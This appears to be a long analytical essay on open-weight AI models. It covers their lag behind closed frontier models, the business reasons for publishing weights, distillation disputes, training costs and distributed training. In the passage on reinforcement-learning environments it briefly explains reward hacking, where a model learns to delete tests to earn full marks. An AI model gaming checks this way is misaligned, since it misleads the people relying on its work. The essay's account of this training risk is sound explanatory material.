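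O'Reilly overstates how quickly Microsoft's server declined, since it kept a substantial market share for many years. But his account fits the earlier cases well. Volunteers could rewrite Unix one utility at a time, and Firefox's extensions were its most original feature.

For AI he recommends similarly separating the model, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and the application. Many people already work on the software around the model. Addy Osmani, who runs a conference with O'Reilly, told him that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights", but that the people he works with constantly rewrite this software. Current AI, a public-private partnership, has raised about $400 million of a planned $2.5 billion and is assembling a complete AI product from open parts.

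This kind of openness could keep the market competitive regardless of who trains the models. It is much weaker evidence that open developers could train better ones. A community that only builds around a model still has to wait for somebody to release the next one. O'Reilly himself complains that with each new frontier model, more of the product's behaviour moves into the weights, where outsiders can't edit it.

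### People, data and compute

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, wants the community to build the model itself. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) compares open weights to a program released without its source code, and says that only Marin and Ai2 are committed to opening everything. He credits a colleague with the idea that any large AI project needs people, data and compute. He reports that plenty of people want to help, and he thinks open projects can solve the remaining problems with data. He considers compute the hard part, and proposes that institutions donate and share their idle machines.

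Recht predicts that if there were a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5, the community would learn within months to train it a thousand times more efficiently. He cites as evidence DAWNBench, a Stanford contest in which teams competed to train models to a fixed accuracy as quickly and cheaply as possible. The contest is an encouraging precedent for making a known capability cheaper, but the fixed accuracy was a known target, like the tail lights in Microsoft's 1998 memo, and teams didn't have to exceed it. Cheaper training would still help open developers go beyond existing capabilities, because they could run more experiments on the same budget.

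His plan for idle machines is harder to defend, because training one large model can't be split up as easily as Stockfish's test games. For its largest run, a 535 billion parameter model begun in August 2026, Marin used 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each rather than pooled idle computers. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits the computing to a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang. The team worked openly, publishing its plans and a prediction of the model's final score and letting anyone follow the training live, but the run depended on one donor.

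Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would replace such gifts with public money, and argue that open source must "go public" to win. A normal computer and free tools are enough to contribute to ordinary open software, but no longer enough for large models. Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for pretraining, data, post-training and the machines that run the finished models, because weights are useless to people who can't afford to run them. They also point out that many open-source programmers now work with closed coding assistants, which record their corrections and preferences. Volunteers may therefore be supplying closed laboratories with training data that open projects don't get.

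The best evidence from Tan and colleagues comes from LAION, a non-profit that trained models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy. Tan and colleagues, one of whom works at LAION, report that its models linking text with images and sound matched or beat similar models from closed laboratories at the time of their release. The sound model had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, against 6 million for a popular Llama model and 170,000 for the small version of Olmo 3. Public computing can therefore bring a community to the frontier, but the image models followed a design that OpenAI had published, and all of these models were far cheaper to train than a leading language model.

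Public funding has a weaker record with language models. European governments paid for separate French, Finnish, Swedish and Norwegian models, among others, dividing the computing among so many projects that none had enough for a frontier model. Twenty European institutions have since combined their efforts in OpenEuroLLM and received more than 10 million chip-hours, about seven times what Ai2 used for its 32-billion-parameter model, although the chips differ. So far the consortium has released only small models, and Tan and colleagues call the quality of Europe's multilingual models unremarkable compared with Qwen or Kimi.

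Critics of the idea expect public projects to be slow and vulnerable to capture by special interests. Tan and colleagues respond by citing CERN, GPS and the early internet as government-funded successes. But none of these had to keep pace with private companies spending far more on the same thing, as a public project at the AI frontier would. Siegel, who founded Open Athena and also wants public grants for computing, concedes that the race at the frontier "may well stay with the giants". He thinks most of what the world needs from AI doesn't require the most capable model. He may be right, but an open project that accepts this is no longer trying to lead the frontier.

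### Whose freedom

In response to Recht's essay, his colleague Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* that open source succeeded without achieving the goal of free software. Stallman and his allies wanted to free computer users, but the movement ended up freeing developers, who share code and often build closed products on it. An ordinary Android phone depends on a great deal of open code, yet its owner can change hardly any of what it does. Kelkar doesn't consider this a betrayal, because the world changed around the movement. But he expects the same outcome for open AI unless its supporters decide whom they want to free.

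Researchers, companies and governments agree for now on open weights and shared development, but their goals are quite different. Researchers want to understand how models work, companies want to avoid high prices, and governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. People who disagreed about the purpose of Linux could all use the same code with almost no effect on one another. Training is different because chips training one model can't train another at the same time. When Ai2 released its small Olmicro models for researchers in late 2026, Marin had already committed all of its donated chips to one large model.

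## Open-weight models near the frontier, 2025 to December 2026

Marin's fully open Snowball is at least nine months behind open-weight models of similar size, so if an open model takes the lead soon, it will probably be one whose developer publishes only the weights. The best of these open-weight models came close to the frontier in 2026, but estimates of their lag range from about two to ten months, depending mainly on the method.

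### Measuring the lag

Raschka used the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years. For each open-weight release, he found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. On that date, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

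On this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until an open release shortens it. The lag at release has followed no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It averaged over every day in the period to avoid picking particular dates. For each day, it took the best open model on its general index, which combines many benchmarks, and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To decide this, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having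 caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time.

That rule favors open models. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Their margins of error overlap so much that the two could count as level under the rule. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

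Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data collected by METR, a group that measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would handle tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their current rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But that assumes open developers would keep up their pace with hardly anyone ahead of them to follow, which nobody has shown.

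Governments measure the gap in cybersecurity separately because they worry about attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed like closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US standards agency, NIST, also found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model in cybersecurity, but a six-month-old one overall.

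Those comparisons matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and the institute warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that by October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

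| Measure | Period | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated cyberattack (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months for Kimi, 6 for Ergo |

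### Why the true lag may be longer

*How far behind are open models* found a much larger gap between open and closed models on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks open developers may prepare their models for public test questions more aggressively than closed laboratories do, which would help explain the difference.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show how much the choice of test can matter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on Agent Arena, which ranks models using real users' praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands, it came 13th, although it was the best open-weight model. Both results come from 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

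Open models also trail closed ones on long documents and professional work. Mozilla reports that when models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. In a test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, that lead predicts a score of about 63% for Fable in direct comparisons.

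All these measures also leave out closed models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic, for example, declined to release its Mythos model publicly because of its hacking ability. If a laboratory finished a model two months before selling it, a measured lag of three months would really be five. But open developers also hold models back, so the true lag exceeds the measured one only by the difference between the two delays. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* finds that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American companies often take a hundred days or more.

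### Has an open-weight model ever led?

The laboratories that built some of the leading language models of 2018 published the weights. OpenAI released GPT-1's weights that June, but it withheld GPT-2's for nine months in 2019 and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020.

Since then, no broad measure seems to have put an open-weight model clearly first. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index up to mid-2026. The gap ranged from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 9.8 months. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, open models had repeatedly caught up but "not materially led", according to *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* by the investor Tunguz (2026).

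Kimi K3.1 Pro probably came closest to the frontier. When Moonshot began selling access on 23 October 2026, the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before, though its weights weren't released for another 12 days. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index that week.

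The closed laboratories then moved ahead again. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, which may explain part of the wider gap.

Open models have led on narrower tests. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered one ranking of website code in first place. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with K3, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so they probably flatter K3. Even so, K3 matched one of the two leading models on many kinds of work. Open models would set the pace only if closed laboratories repeatedly had to catch up with them.

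### Months instead of years

A lag of three to seven months is very short for software. Linux gained read-copy update nine years after Sequent's Unix did, and matched most of DTrace after 13 years. Even Leela Chess Zero took about a year and a half to pass AlphaZero.

AI also improves much faster, so a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in capability. At Mozilla's rates, the closed models' lead of 4.4 months is the difference between a seven-hour task and a twelve-hour one. The comparison also depends on when each lag starts. Nutch's developers had their own version of MapReduce running about half a year after Google published its paper, but more than two years after Google wrote the program. The AI lags start when a company puts a model on sale, which is more like publishing the paper. Measured from that point, today's open developers are roughly as fast as Nutch's small team was.

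### The companies that publish the weights

Companies, not volunteers, built the models at the top of these rankings, and most of those companies had a business that benefits when other people use AI.

Nvidia has the simplest reason to support open models, which is that they help it sell chips. RedMonk points out that the profit on this hardware can pay for Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia reportedly plans to spend $26 billion on open models, more than three times the $8 billion state fund that helps finance Chinese AI companies. Nvidia is betting that open models increase demand for chips, although investors seem to have feared in January 2025 that cheap ones would reduce it, when DeepSeek's success briefly cut Nvidia's market value by more than half a trillion dollars. If closed laboratories slowed down and bought fewer chips, Nvidia would have even more reason to help other developers.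 But those laboratories and the cloud companies that serve them are important customers, and Nvidia might not want to fund their rivals too openly.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, so its Qwen models can bring it customers, much as Android brought people to Google's search. Google's open Gemma models may do the same for its own cloud. Amazon also has a large cloud business, but it held out longer against giving models away. Matt Garman, who runs that business, said at its 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." About a year later, on 1 December 2026, Amazon published Ergo's weights. It most likely did so because companies can pay to run Ergo on Amazon's machines, which lets Amazon earn something back without charging for the model.

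DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable business to protect. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing research earns respect and attracts talented people, while keeping it closed gives only a temporary advantage. Moonshot depends on investors, including Alibaba, and sells access to its own models. It charged $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Publishing the weights advertises that service, especially to foreign customers who might hesitate to depend on a little-known Chinese company.

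The Chinese state also helps. According to RedMonk, it subsidises companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai because it regards open-weight models as a way to reach its goal of leading in AI by 2030. RedMonk doubts that anyone knows how long the support will last as costs rise. Similarly, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* says the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

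### Meta withdraws and returns

Meta depended least on selling models, since advertising paid for them, but it was still the least consistent about releasing weights. It announced and released Llama 2 on the same day. It described the largest Llama 3.1 model 96 days before publishing the weights. In April 2025 it announced Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, but never released the weights.

In July 2025, a year after comparing Llama with Linux, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Safety may not have been the only reason, since the Llama 4 models that Meta released had disappointed many developers and the company was spending heavily on a new laboratory.

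Meta released Muse Spark, its laboratory's first major model, as a closed product in April 2026. It called the model "not suitable for open sourcing" but later promised to open it. In early August, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, under the permissive Apache licence, with the weights "coming soon". RedMonk notes that before those weights arrived, Meta announced a newer version whose weights would also come soon.

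With Glimmer, Meta returned to releasing open models, but not to its 2024 ambition of leading the industry with them. Its more capable Spark model came first and stayed closed. Google does much the same with Gemma, which it distils from its closed Gemini models. Companies that follow this pattern could publish open weights for years without trying to lead with them.

### Asking hosts for a share

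Weights have become too large for most people to use at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Even heavy compression leaves 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer to run. Most users will therefore rent the model from a company that hosts it, and the developer earns nothing from those customers unless the licence requires the host to pay.

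Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot an opportunity to ask for part of their revenue. If a host earned $100 million a year from Kimi and agreed to pay 15%, Moonshot would get $15 million towards its next model. MongoDB's 2018 licence mainly deterred cloud companies, whereas an agreement like Moonshot's could make them a source of income.

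Alibaba licenses its models differently depending on their size. It released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. The small model attracts developers, while Alibaba presumably considers the large one too expensive to give to competitors.

These terms may be hard to enforce. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, a licence that relies on copyright may have little force against a company that never signed it. Some of the industry is also moving towards standard terms without such conditions. Nvidia already uses the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence for 19 models, and in August 2026 the foundation asked the Open Source Initiative to approve it. Revenue-sharing terms fail the Open Source Definition, but they could give a developer a reason to keep publishing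 models even if it doesn't sell chips or cloud computing.

### Learning from the leaders

Distillation, the most disputed explanation for the short lag, can be cheap. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a closed model total 20 billion tokens, which would cost about $400,000 at the output price of Claude Opus 5.5. The answers can also show methods of reasoning and coding that would take much longer to develop independently.

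In July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the White House floated sanctions and a ban on US companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies signed it within days. Google and OpenAI eventually signed too, but Anthropic did not. Mozilla reports that the US government debated the ban and decided against it.

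On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). The complaint is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use the models to build competitors. Distillation itself isn't illegal, and laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It also quoted an unnamed US official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

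The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some support to the second view. Moonshot began selling it 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. That left little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them, though Moonshot could have used answers from older closed models. Moonshot also did substantial work of its own. According to 问舟, it trained the earlier K3 further with reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas and changed part of the design so that long texts take less computation to process. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and scale, and estimates that it narrowed the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

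But "known areas" are ones that somebody else has already explored. R1 came soon after OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the cost. Even developers who never copied another model's answers would benefit from knowing what works, as Hadoop's creators benefited from Google's papers.

A simple model shows why the size of the lag can't settle how much open developers depend on the leaders. Suppose closed models gain one unit of capability a month. Open developers gain *r* units a month through their own work, plus *d* for every unit by which they trail, because the leaders supply answers to train on and examples to follow. The gap is steady when both sides advance equally fast:

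*r* + *d* × gap = 1, so gap = (1 − *r*) / *d*

Very different values then produce the same lag of four months:

| | Own progress (*r*) | Help from the leaders (*d*) | If closed models stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 0 | 0.25 | Open models approach the last closed level but never pass it |
| Mostly independent | 0.8 | 0.05 | Open models pass it after about 4.5 months and continue at 80% of the old speed |

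The US official's view is closer to the first row. The view that distillation is one factor among several fits the second row, but it also fits many cases in between, because some of the other factors may depend on the leaders. A partial slowdown would help distinguish the cases. If closed laboratories cut their pace by a fifth, the capability gap would shrink by only a fifth in the dependent case but gradually disappear in the mostly independent case.

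## What the cost of pretraining does to the comparison

Linux is free to copy, but it was expensive to write. The Linux Foundation (2008) estimated that it would cost a company $10.8 billion to reproduce Fedora 9, a free collection of the Linux kernel and thousands of other programs, from scratch. It estimated that Fedora 9's 204.5 million lines of code took close to 60,000 person-years of work, and that the kernel alone would cost $1.4 billion. These figures are rough, because they come from a standard formula that converts lines of code into labour, and the foundation exists to promote Linux. But even if they are ten times too high, Fedora's software cost more than $1 billion.

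Linux therefore differs from a frontier AI model less in total cost than in how that cost was divided into payments. The foundation estimated the kernel at over 7,500 person-years of work. Over the 17 years since Torvalds started, that averages about 440 people working full time, or roughly two for each of the 200 companies that had recently contributed. A later Linux Foundation study found that nearly 1,000 developers worked on each new version, and that more than 70% of contributions came from company employees. No single company had to approve a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, and if one stopped contributing, the others kept all the code it had written.

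A training run needs the money and the chips at about the same time. A developer that runs out of money halfway has a weak model, and a mistake in the data or the settings can waste weeks of computing. The finished model also becomes outdated quickly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic published in December, says that on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August and Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 in September.

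Some of the spending on one model carries over to later ones. In a discussion at *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, guesses that Fable 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with more training. Open developers can also continue training weights that others have published. But nobody has yet shown how to combine many cheap runs into the equivalent of one expensive run, the way Linux developers combine small contributions every day.

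### Which parts volunteers can share

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler described what this sort of sharing requires long before large language models existed. Benkler (2002), in *Coase’s Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, used the term "peer production" for large collaborations that rely on neither prices nor managers to assign the work. He expected them to do well under three conditions:

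- *Divisible work*: people can produce the parts independently and at different times.
- *Small pieces*: most parts take little effort, so weak or occasional motivation is enough. A range of sizes also helps, because some people want to do more than others.
- *Cheap integration*: the project can reject bad contributions and combine the good ones at low cost.

He also assumed that contributors had cheap equipment. He argued that when ordinary PCs can do the work, human creativity becomes the main scarce resource, and people are better than managers at judging which tasks suit them. He thought peer production would work poorly for novels because they are hard to write in small, separate pieces.

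AI development includes several kinds of work, and they meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Work | Divisible? | Small pieces? | Cheap to check and combine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system code | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Training data | Yes | Yes | Partly, since some faults appear only after training |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No, since a badly scored task can harm the model |
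| Changes to the training recipe | Partly | Yes | No, since each test needs a training run |
| Pretraining itself | Only with special methods | No | No |

Tasks for reinforcement learning, often called environments, look especially suitable for volunteers. A task might consist of a broken program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. A programmer could write one in an afternoon without knowing the rest of the project, and open developers have very little good public data of this kind. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, and if a single scoring mistake rewards bad behaviour, intensive training can amplify it. For example, if a task accidentally gives full marks to a model that deletes the tests, the model may learn to delete tests elsewhere. Maintainers would therefore have the difficult job of checking the tasks for such mistakes before every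 large training run.

An open product is still possible when Benkler's conditions aren't met, because companies can also pay for one. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, observes that peer production spread slowly and that open source instead became part of how private firms work. Most of the people who improved Linux after 2000 did so as employees. Benkler's conditions are therefore more useful for predicting who can make the next model than whether anyone will publish it.

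### Final runs, experiments and serving

The cost of a training run depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it takes. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10^24 operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments.

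Many people overlooked that exclusion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) attributes the figure to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, and calls it a "structural refutation" of the idea that frontier training is expensive. The figure doesn't refute that idea, because it covers only the cost of repeating one run with a finished recipe. DeepSeek never disclosed the additional cost of finding the recipe.

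Leading laboratories probably spend more on experiments than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on running finished models for customers and $5 billion on research and development. More of the research and development spending went to experiments than to final training runs.

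More recent laboratory budgets are harder to break down, but one can estimate the price of a training run from its size. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of Nvidia H100 time if each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so it costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips do the same work for less.

| Training run | Operations | Approximate price of the final run |
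|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | $5.6 million |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | $139 million |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3×10^26 | $417 million |
| Anthropic's next large run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5×10^27 | $2.1 billion |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April 2024 that a single run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026. Even the largest of Nesov's guesses is less than half of that, so individual runs have become expensive more slowly than Amodei expected.

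Serving a model is a smaller obstacle, because hosts can charge for it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights just fit on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Renting these at $4 an hour each costs about $280,000 a year, which a busy host can easily recover. Serving also produces information about where a model fails. Tan and colleagues point out that this information stays scattered among the many companies that host an open model, while a closed laboratory collects all of it.

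### A quarter of a million graphics cards

Volunteers have already donated computing on a large scale for chess, so it is natural to ask whether they could donate a training run. Suppose that each has a good gaming graphics card that performs 5×10^13 useful operations a second:

1. The run needs 10^26 / (5×10^13) = 2×10^12 seconds on one card.
2. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds.
3. The run therefore needs 2×10^12 / 8.64 million ≈ 230,000 cards, all working day and night for 100 days.

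That is a large but conceivable number of volunteers. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reported about 2.4×10^18 operations a second at its peak in April 2020, roughly a fifth of what this run would need. If each card drew 300 watts and electricity cost 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, each volunteer would pay about $108. Together they would pay $25 million, well below the $139 million for rented chips, because they would already own the equipment.

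Getting the cards to work on the same model is harder. In ordinary training, the machines combine their results after every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at four bytes each, every machine sends 40 gigabytes per step. That takes 53 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and training requires many thousands of steps.

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo:

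1. Each site receives a full copy of the model.
2. It trains its copy alone for many steps on its own share of the text.
3. It sends the others only the total change in its weights.
4. All the sites average these changes, update their copies and begin again.

The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters released in November 2024. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), up to 14 sites on three continents trained it on a trillion tokens. The sites exchanged their changes to the model every 100 steps and compressed each number from four bytes to one, so they sent 400 times less data. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Meta's Llama 2 13B, released in July 2023, scored 54.8% after conventional training on twice as much text.

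*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and contributors earned cryptocurrency. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, then more than two and a half years old. The contributors trained a useful model without belonging to one organisation, but the run took only about 4.8×10^23 operations, around 210 times fewer than 10^26.

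Covenant used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. If that pace continued, internet training would reach 10^26 operations in the second half of 2029, though two runs are far too few to establish a trend. Neither run relied on home computers. Each site had to hold the whole model, and training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs more than a terabyte. A gaming card has perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes. Splitting one copy of the model among many homes would fit it into memory but require the constant communication that DiLoCo avoids. Internet training therefore looks more promising for linking universities and small data centres than for gathering hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

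### Waiting for the price to fall

Open developers can also wait. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means that a given level of ability needs a sixth as much computing after one year. If a laboratory spends $1 billion to reach some level, the cost of reaching it *t* years later is:

cost = $1 billion / 6^*t*

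| Delay | Cost of matching the result | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $639 million | 36% |
| 6 months | $408 million | 59% |
| 1 year | $167 million | 83% |
| 2 years | $28 million | 97% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 fit this rate reasonably well. Grogan cites estimates of $60–100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. With costs falling sixfold a year, matching it 21 months later should have cost about $3–4 million. DeepSeek-V3, released at that point, cost $5.6 million and was better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. Ordinary users benefit from the same effect. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

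A project that waits two years can therefore match a result that cost $1 billion for about $28 million, much as GNU's programmers eventually reproduced nearly all of Unix. But a developer that wants to stay three months behind, as Moonshot has, saves only about a third on the final run.

A follower saves more on experiments than on the training run. Suppose the leader spent $4 billion on experiments before its $1 billion run. A follower that knew which ideas had worked might need only $400 million for experiments and $639 million for the run. Its total would be about a fifth of the leader's. Published papers supply part of this knowledge, and distillation from the leader's outputs can replace some of the training. This would help explain how Chinese companies remain close with smaller budgets.

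But falling costs don't help open developers take the lead. The sixfold gain applies to results already achieved, and a richer laboratory can use the same methods to go further. Some of the gain also comes from methods that closed laboratories keep secret. If published methods gave only a threefold gain each year, reproducing the $1 billion result after two years would cost $111 million, four times as much as in the table. The rate might also fall during a slowdown, because researchers would run fewer of the experiments behind these gains.

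### Smaller runs than outsiders assumed

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its training runs had been smaller than many people thought. According to 机器之心, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's first publication of its pretraining results over time, attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Kaplan thought a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, but he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

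Anthropic had a reason to publicise this, because California and New York use 10^26 operations to help define which models their safety laws cover, and Anthropic has argued since June for a limit of 10^25. But the statement is specific, and outside evaluators with access to the company could check it. Its main weakness is the word "most", which, as Nesov notes in his reply to backslashN, allows the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He thinks they did.

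The disclosure suggests that open developers are limited less by money than by know-how. If $139 million buys a run big enough for many frontier models, dozens of companies and several governments could afford one. Nathan Lambert has also observed in Interconnects that building competitive models stayed within reach of more companies than many people expected, and that the firms that gave up, such as Databricks and 01.AI, look like exceptions. But these cheaper runs depend on methods that took years of experiments to find, and Anthropic has not published most of them, so an outsider with the same chips and budget would probably get a worse model.

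Anthropic's data also suggests that pretraining accounts for less of the recent progress than its cost implies. Researchers measure the quality of pretraining by "loss", which is lower when a model predicts text better. Each company measures it on its own texts, so only models from the same company can be compared:

| Model | Pretraining loss | General ability on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
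| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and o3, mostly through reinforcement learning, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored lower. A group that can't afford pretraining could therefore start from somebody else's open weights and still make large advances, like the one DeepSeek made when it turned its own V3 into R1. This is the best argument against the idea that the cost of pretraining alone keeps outsiders from the frontier. But such a group would still need a company to publish a good base model, and reinforcement learning at the frontier has become expensive too.

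### Research that runs on computing

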